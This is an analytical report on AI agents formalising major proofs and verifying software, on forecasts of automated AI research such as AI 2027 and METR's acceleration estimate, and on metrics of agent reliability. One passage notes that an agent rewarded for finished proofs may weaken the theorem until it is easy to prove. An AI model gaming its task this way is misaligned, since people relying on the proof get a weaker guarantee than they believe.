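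The agents received little human direction. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, occasionally told them what to prioritise, such as a theorem of Mazur's that the proof depends on. But they also had a published argument to follow, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof. They had to fill in an immense amount of detail, but they didn't have to discover why the theorem is true. Buzzard told The Next Web that the result adds nothing new to mathematics, but shows a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

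### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem sorts them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles. One member of the Lean community forum (2024) thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise such a long proof, but considered it a good challenge for AI.

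In the first seven months of 2026, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University used AI agents to formalise part of the classification of finite simple groups, covering four major theorems in 994,000 lines of Lean. In early September, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reported a team member's view that the full classification was still a very long way off. Less than eight weeks later, the company Axiom Math released a formalisation of all of it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that over 24 days, its staff directed dozens of agents that produced 43.1 million lines. The Tsinghua team had written about 2% as many. A forecaster who extrapolated from that team's progress would have expected to wait many years, so a low completion score can also make a finished result look further away than it is.

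People did more in the project described in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors, and they gave the agents an initial plan that divided the proof into 108 milestones.

The agents also couldn't simply transcribe the literature, because parts of it were wrong. Most of the errors were minor, such as misprints, but 34 were more substantial. The most serious affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem is true but its proof, published in 1986, was wrong because one of its claims fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a repair, which required a new theorem. Human readers had missed the error for 40 years, but the agents could not get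 past it because the kernel would not accept the false step.

### Proving that software cannot crash

Formal verification applies the same method to programs. The theorem describes how a program behaves, and its proof covers every input the theorem allows, whereas testers can try only some of them. Trying every ten-byte input at a billion per second would take about 38 million years.

The usual reference point for the effort of verifying software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification describes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and the proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4, on 64-bit Arm processors,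 stops applications from learning information without authorisation.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, from a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check written into the code). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

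No valid proof can show that a program never crashes if it can crash, so Claude had to patch some of the libraries before it could complete their proofs. Some of the bugs it found had gone unnoticed for years.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). If all 15 people credited on Anthropic's post had worked on it full time for a month, that would be 15 person-months for 123 libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proof's length at 180 million lines, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) refers to a billion.

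The comparison with seL4 makes Claude's work look more impressive than it is, because Claude's proofs establish much less. A compression library that always returned an empty file would meet a no-crash requirement, but it would fail a specification like seL4's, which covers what the code is supposed to do. Anthropic also released specifications for other targets that it could not prove, so the 123 libraries are not a success rate. Even so, the work shows that a useful guarantee now takes much less effort to produce.

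### The price of a finished result

Nobody knows how much time or how many tokens it would have taken to pass the last test for the rebuilt program gotree. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was completed, and Anthropic reported that it took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. That is roughly 200,000 tokens for each intermediate theorem in the proof and 460 for each line of Lean, so most of what the agents wrote was reasoning, failed attempts and revisions. At an illustrative price of $25 per million, the output tokens would cost $150,000, not counting the text that the agents read.

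Smaller results need far fewer resources. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days.

These figures still leave out some of the work. The six billion tokens seem to cover only the successful run, although earlier failed attempts supplied about 7% of the proof's non-boilerplate lines. The agents also built on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers spent years writing. And companies have more reason to announce proofs they finished than proofs they abandoned, so the 11 days are the time one success took and don't show how much effort to expect from a typical attempt.

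### When the theorem is the wrong one

A kernel checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the theorem means what its author intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The input was the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system's translation required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the translated claim.

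Such errors are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, models described real software systems in a formal language, and their descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. When asked to describe one program, a model essentially reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced the program's algorithm. An agent rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the theorem until it is easy to prove.

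The danger depends on how much a person has to read. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that Claude had proved the same statement as the one in Mathlib. The classification theorem is harder to check because it needs definitions of all the families and exceptions. A specification for a large program can be longer still. The cryptography company Succinct found the definitions harder to write than the proofs when it used Claude to verify one of its protocols (*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*).

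A correct specification can still be too narrow to rule out the failures that matter to users. The proofs for the 123 libraries treat each program as single-threaded, meaning that it does one thing at a time, and assume a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Most servers and many laptops use x86 processors. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that experts had produced with the help of AI models, covering the complete run of an x86 program under Linux.

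Failures in verified software often come from parts that the proof doesn't cover. Ten agents built lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct without human help. Later testing with generated inputs, described on the blog kirancodes, found inputs that crashed lean-zip and a memory bug in the software that runs Lean programs. The agents' proofs covered neither problem. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a cryptographic system whose makers had announced that its core components were formally verified. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have developers list which properties they have proved and what they trust without proof.

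Proof assistants can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. This kind of error is easier to control than thousands of separate mistakes in specifications, because repairing one shared checker protects everyone who uses it.

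### How much of AI research a proof can cover

Some engineering for AI research could use these methods. For example, an agent that rewrites a data-processing program to run faster could prove that the new version gives the same output as the old one. Writing the formal description can expose faults even if nobody completes a proof. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts.

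However, most claims in machine learning are not theorems, because whether a training method works depends on the data and chance as well as the code. No one has formally defined a helpful answer or a promising research direction either, so a kernel cannot check an agent's work for these qualities.

People had also chosen the goals of all three projects in advance. The two mathematical projects started from known theorems and published arguments, and the software project started from existing tests. The agents that wrote the two rejected machine-learning papers had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer a question, and did so badly. A proof would not have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake in its pilot experiment at Epoch AI. If the specification had contained the same low token limit, the code could have matched it and still cut off the models' answers.

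## From benchmark scores to forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters have to use benchmark scores to estimate when AI systems will do AI research on their own. The best-known attempt is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the scenario's starting point, a "superhuman coder", will arrive. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The AI must also use little enough computing power that the company can run 30 copies per research engineer on 5% of its total. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not choosing which experiments to run.

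### Extending a trend or adding up gaps

Their first method extends METR's time-horizon trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assuming a doubling time of about 4.5 months. The forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and their lengths were based on how long the best engineers took, but raised the estimate to ten years to account for the differences between those conditions and METR's test suite.

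Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes ten doublings, or 45 months at a steady pace. Reaching ten years takes just over 16 doublings, or 73 months. But both forecasters gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. In that case, reaching the two targets would take 29 and 37 months, and reaching a horizon of any length would take less than 45. Whether growth accelerates therefore matters about as much as which target is right. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, and its median date was 2027 for both forecasters. A month later, Lifland revised the model and his median moved to 2029.

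The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems that METR also uses to calculate its time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and predicted that agents would match the best human experts in 2026. They then estimated how long AI developers would need to close each remaining gap between those problems and an engineer's real job. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. The table gives their median estimates in months, at the pace of progress in 2024.

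| Gap remaining after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

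The medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, not counting any speedup from AI. The forecasters disagreed most about the gap between working with and without tests. FutureSearch's forecasters pointed out that agents checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs about three times. Lifland expected a smaller gap, but acknowledged that progress on easily graded tasks had repeatedly been surprisingly fast while its real-world effects had been smaller than expected.

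Both methods require 80% reliability. The first gets a date by extending the trend in 80% horizons. For the second, Lifland guessed that an agent matching the best experts on RE-Bench would succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks, and converted this into an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. The later coding milestones keep the 80% requirement, and none of the named gaps includes time for reaching higher reliability.

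Lifland and Jurkovic called their choice of an 80% success rate highly uncertain. Human engineers fail too, so an AI with equally balanced skills might need a success rate somewhat below 50% on such tasks. Current AI systems are much more uneven and might need over 90%. The forecasters chose 80% partly because METR publishes that horizon. They left the uncertainty out of the model because they reasoned that a stricter reliability requirement can be treated as a longer horizon. That is true, but the adjustment can be very large. Requiring 99% instead of 80% is equivalent to requiring an 80% horizon 22 times as long under the half-life model, or 41 times as long under a logistic curve with a fivefold gap. Jurkovic's horizon of a month and a half would become roughly three to five years, beyond the top of Jurkovic's own 80% range.

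### What a stricter standard costs in months

If horizons at every level of reliability double at the same pace, a stricter standard delays the date at which agents can do tasks of a given length by

log₂(ratio of the two horizons) × doubling time.

The 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon under the half-life model and about 207 times as long under the logistic curve, or 6.1 and 7.7 doublings. The table converts these doublings into months, along with the smaller step from the 80% standard in AI 2027.

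| Change in required reliability | Ratio | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 99%, half-life | 22 | 4.5 | 16 months | 18 months | 31 months |
| 80% to 99%, logistic | 41 | 5.4 | 19 months | 21 months | 38 months |
| 50% to 99%, half-life | 69 | 6.1 | 22 months | 24 months | 43 months |
| 50% to 99%, logistic | 207 | 7.7 | 28 months | 31 months | 54 months |

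The 3.6-month figure is the recent doubling time Faisal reported for METR's November results. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, gives METR's February 2026 estimate for models released since 2023 as 122.6 days (about four months), with a confidence interval of 100 to 149 days. That uncertainty alone would put the delay from 50% to 99% between 20 and 38 months.

If the 50% horizon reached a working week in November 2026, the 99% horizon would reach it between September 2028 and March 2029 at the current pace. Press coverage can hide this delay. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes METR's trend as the length of task that an agent can complete "reliably", although METR's main figure uses a 50% success rate.

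These dates assume that the ratios between the horizons stay fixed. The 50% and 80% horizons grew at similar rates for years, but Opus 4.6's were unusually far apart. If the 99% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, the delay gets longer over time. The ratios also come from curves that nobody has tested at 99%, and from an older set of tasks than the one used to estimate the 3.6-month doubling time.

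If progress accelerates, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the delays fall from 22 and 28 months to 17 and 20. The calculation also applies to an agent that gets a task right on its first attempt with no help. With a good automatic checker, an agent could become dependable sooner, even with a much lower success rate.

### When scores understate readiness

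Faulty tasks can cause errors in the other direction by failing an agent that did nothing wrong. According to a comment on a forum page kept by tdko, GPT-5's 50% horizon would be 161 minutes without such failures, compared with the official 137. By the same conversion, the difference is less than a month of progress at the current pace, although faulty tasks would distort a 99% horizon far more.

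Public scores also omit models that companies use internally but haven't released. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best internal models would be about 1.2 months ahead of public ones when a superhuman coder arrived, with an 80% range from about a week to six months. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 1.2-month lead lengthens it by about a quarter, and a six-month lead more than triples it.

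The effect of a small test budget is harder to express in months. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's data that agents cost about a thirtieth as much as people on the median task, and a tenth to a fifth as much on average. An employer could therefore pay for more attempts or longer reasoning and still save money. Tight limits can also hide progress. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities, it found none in WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Progress on other measures did accelerate, around the time that developers began using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's limits may explain the difference, because recent training has not focused on working under such conditions.

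Weak agent software can make agents fail completely at a task they could do with better software. The Claude agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem failed until Anthropic gave them a better way to coordinate. With the earlier software, they would have scored zero on a benchmark, and a correction expressed in months could not have shown how close they were to succeeding. But someone still has to build the better software, so success with it is only partial evidence that agents are ready for autonomous work.

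### Forecasting from speed-up instead

The AI Futures Project has since looked for ways to forecast without time horizons. Its next milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its member Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

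By August, the group preferred another method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, object that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They instead estimate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The time remaining is

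log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) × 5 = 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

This model doesn't use a success rate because an engineer's uplift already reflects the agent's failures. If checking and repairing an agent's work takes as long as doing the work, the uplift is 1, whatever the agent scores on a benchmark. But uplift is hard to measure. METR's trial with software developers found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR (2026) considers probably too low because the trial missed tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, this disagreement can move the forecast by more than two years, since the automated coder is 13 months away at an uplift of 4, 33 months away at 1.2 and 44 months away at 1.04.

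METR (2026) tried to get better figures by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked about speed and value separately because people with AI tools often do extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the usual time, but the project may not benefit much. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

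Even the value figures may be too high. In an earlier METR study, developers overestimated their time savings from AI by an average of 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the new survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

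The respondents' answers also lead to very different forecasts. They put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If value gains stand in for coding uplift, the rise over the first year implies a doubling time of about seven months and an automated coder in August 2028, while the expected rise over the second year implies 20 months and 2033.

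### The November 2026 update

Less than three months after the August forecast, the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately make progress much slower. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

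The forecasters' main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters take to mean that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The 1.7 figure also puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. By contrast, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress was at only about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

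The update combines several extrapolations. Extending a linear trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives a date of the end of 2027 or earlier. Extending the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extending the share of R&D tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. Several of the methods also rely on the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

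METR had unusually close access to Anthropic: its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

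The public part of the speed-up estimate comes from benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, so the forecast shares some of their limitations. METR compares this year's rise in scores with earlier rises, which cancels out the error if scores always overstate useful ability by the same number of points, but not if developers have started to train more heavily on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. METR itself considers the link between these scores and broader real-world ability uncertain.

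The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (opened in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's trend changed by a similar amount a year later. Both companies may therefore have had the same one-off gain from a new training method, with little help from coding agents. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. METR had accepted that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

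Unreleased models strengthen METR's case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump, but that including the unreleased models rules this out and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures progress without any tasks to complete. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to choose a pass mark or agree on a rubric.

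In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a new model assigned to the correct token rose 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

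The later rate covers less than a year, and it might reflect a backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of human research at once, along with a catch-up in computing power. If so, the earlier rate was unusually low and the later one unusually high, and AI systems doing research need not have contributed much to either.

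Loss also misses much of what makes an agent useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, the sharp break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two indexes that combine many benchmarks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

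Loss has the same weakness for forecasting that the AI Futures Project found in time horizons. Nobody knows how low a model's loss must be for it to do research autonomously, so a faster fall in loss is evidence of faster progress but doesn't show when a model would reach that point.

### Speeding up researchers and replacing them

An unreliable agent can still speed up research considerably. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task alone. With a success rate of 50%, the task takes the researcher an average of six hours, so the researcher gets through 1.7 times as much work. At 80% the factor is 3.3, and any success rate above 10% saves time. These figures assume that the check catches every failure.

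Without the researcher, an agent must be much more reliable. If a project consists of 20 such tasks and each must succeed for the next to be worth doing, an agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks completes about 1% of projects, while one that succeeds at 99% completes 82%.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is consistent with this difference. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously, even though METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw signs that such contributions could come soon. METR's *Notes* list a much more cautious forecast from February 2026, nine months before the assessment. That forecast, from a model by Thomas Kwa, predicted 99% automation of AI R&D (a share of the work, not a success rate) in about 2032.

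The work that people still do also limits the gains from partial automation. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. More code does not always lead to more finished software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica story on a study in which a human review bottleneck absorbed the gains from coding agents.

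Forecasts based on uplift therefore have to account for reliability in their later stages, even if they can ignore it early on. In the ten-hour example, the researcher's hour of briefing and checking limits the speed-up to a factor of ten, even if the agent never fails. To reach the factor of 20 that Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder, the researcher could spend only half an hour per task on average. If briefing and checking took 15 minutes, the agent would need a success rate of 97.5%. An exponential trend from 2 to 20 assumes that uplift keeps growing at the same rate even while people check less and less.

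Partial automation might close the gap, since faster research can also make agents more reliable. The current doubling time of 3.6 months presumably already includes some help from AI. If AI doubled the pace again, the 22 to 28 months between 50% and 99% reliability would shrink to 11 to 14. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

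## Metrics that require a stated reliability

Forecasters can't account for reliability unless someone measures it, and averaging scores over attempts or requirements doesn't measure it. Several proposed metrics set a standard first, then report how often an agent meets it, how much meeting it costs, or how many errors remain afterwards. These metrics need data that most benchmarks don't collect, and developers can game all of them.

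### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company handles much the same request thousands of times. Pass^k is the chance of succeeding in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts.

If an agent succeeds on c of n recorded attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is

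C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 18 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass^10 is 43,758/184,756, or 24%. Raising the measured rate of 0.9 to the tenth power gives 35%, which is too high on average, because chance errors in the measured rate push its tenth power up by more than they pull it down.

In the original tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

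*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a larger scale, running 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. An attempt succeeded only if it left the company's records in exactly the right state. Two of the models had almost the same success rate but very different reliability.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
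|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| At least one success in 20 attempts (pass@20) | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Success on all 20 attempts (pass^20) | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| Tasks with 20 successes | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks with no successes | 147 | 31 |

Kimi K3 is the better choice for a user who can check results and discard bad ones, because it eventually succeeds on nearly every task. Astra is better when each action takes effect immediately, especially if the user can learn which tasks it always fails. Li and colleagues calculated pass^20 by raising each task's measured success rate to the 20th power. The unbiased estimate is instead the share of tasks with 20 successes, which is 45.6% for Astra and 13.4% for Kimi K3.

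Evaluators must run every task several times to calculate pass^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) objects that many publications give only a single-attempt success rate, often from one run, and rarely state how many runs they used. A developer can make pass^k look better by choosing a small k, choosing easy tasks, or reducing the randomness in the model's output. With less randomness, the agent tends to repeat whatever worked on the exact wording of the test, but it may still fail when a customer words the request differently.

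### Reliability under changed conditions

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as only one of four parts of reliability. The others are robustness, predictability and safety, and the paper's twelve metrics cover all four. They base this division on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

The robustness score is an agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1. The altered conditions were reworded instructions, a different format for the data that tools return, and injected faults such as failed tool calls. For predictability, the agent was asked after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. The main predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent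 breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations. The overall average excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% would still have a high average.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and GAIA, running each task five times. GAIA is a set of 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing and work with files. Over that period, success rates rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they were not much more consistent, and on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures. Most models coped well with injected faults, but many still failed when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

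The study used only two benchmarks, each with one kind of agent software, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The newest models it tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The scores also mean little on their own, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for consistency, and one that succeeds on 10% of tasks under both ordinary and altered conditions gets a perfect score for robustness. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 for consistency instead of the true value of 0.

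Khanal and colleagues studied how reliability changes with task length. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks, using two kinds of agent software, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the simpler software, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The decline varied by type of work. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks but only the fourth highest on the longest, so ranking models by their reliability on short tasks may not give the correct order for long ones.

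Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, but in their own data it fell more slowly for eight of the ten models. They treat a long task (30 minutes to two hours) as about four short ones, so independent errors would turn a success rate of p on short tasks into p⁴ on long ones. For DeepSeek V3 that predicts 74%, but the observed rate was 84.8%. The slower decline fits the reanalysis of METR's data that led Ord to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate, although a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce it.

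### The cost of a correct result

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average to get a correct result. Their formula leaves out the cost of finding out which attempt is correct. If someone checks every attempt and the check is never wrong, the cost per correct result is

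(a + c) / p,

where a is the cost of an attempt and c is the cost of a check.

Suppose one agent costs $20 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $5 and succeeds 10% of the time. If checking is free, each correct result costs an average of $40 with the first agent and $50 with the second. But the second agent requires an average of ten checks per correct result, compared with two for the first, so its disadvantage grows as checks become more expensive.

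| | $20 agent, 50% success | $5 agent, 10% success |
|---|---|---|
| Free check, retry after failure | $40 | $50 |
| $10 check, retry after failure | $60 | $150 |
| $100 check, retry after failure | $240 | $1,050 |
| $10 check, $40 repair after failure | $50 | $51 |
| $100 check, $40 repair after failure | $140 | $141 |

The last two rows assume that a person repairs a failed attempt instead of discarding it. Each task then needs one attempt, one check and, with probability 1 − p, one repair at a cost of r, so the cost per correct result is

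a + c + (1 − p)r.

Repairing is cheaper than retrying when r is less than (a + c)/p, the expected cost of getting a new correct result from the agent.

If each repair costs $40, the two agents cost almost the same. This comparison probably understates the cost of the $5 agent, whose failed attempts may need more work. A person also has to repair 90% of the $5 agent's output, so a low total cost doesn't show that an agent can work alone. To judge autonomy, a reader needs to see the cost of human work separately.

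Real checks are also imperfect. If a check accepts every correct result and 5% of wrong ones, the $20 agent produces 0.05 undetected errors per correct result and the $5 agent produces 0.45. If each undetected error does $1,000 of damage, that adds $50 to the cost of each correct result from the $20 agent and $450 to the cost of each one from the $5 agent.

An employer can always give the task to a person, so Erol and colleagues include a human expert, whom they assume to be almost always right, when they look for the cheapest method for each problem. If an expert would do the task for $500, nobody should pay $1,050 for the $5 agent's version. The Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, uses the same idea to track "autoflation", which is how much the cost of a fixed bundle of projects falls when a client uses the cheapest method that gives acceptable work. A project that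 AI can't do acceptably counts as no saving. If a bundle consists of two $100 projects and AI can do one of them for $10, its cost falls from $200 to $110, or by 45%. One wrongly accepted project can distort this figure, so every AI result that evaluators had marked as a success was audited.

### When every attempt contains the same mistake

The formula (a + c)/p gives the wrong cost when an agent repeats its errors. Suppose the $20 agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 50%, so with a $10 check the formula gives $60 per correct result. But a correct result costs $30 on the tasks the agent can solve, and more attempts won't produce one on the rest.

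Less extreme differences between tasks cause the same problem. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, a correct result costs $33 on an easy task and $300 on a hard one. A client who needs every task done will pay an average of $167 per task, almost three times what the formula gives for the average success rate. Evaluators therefore have to calculate each task's cost before averaging.

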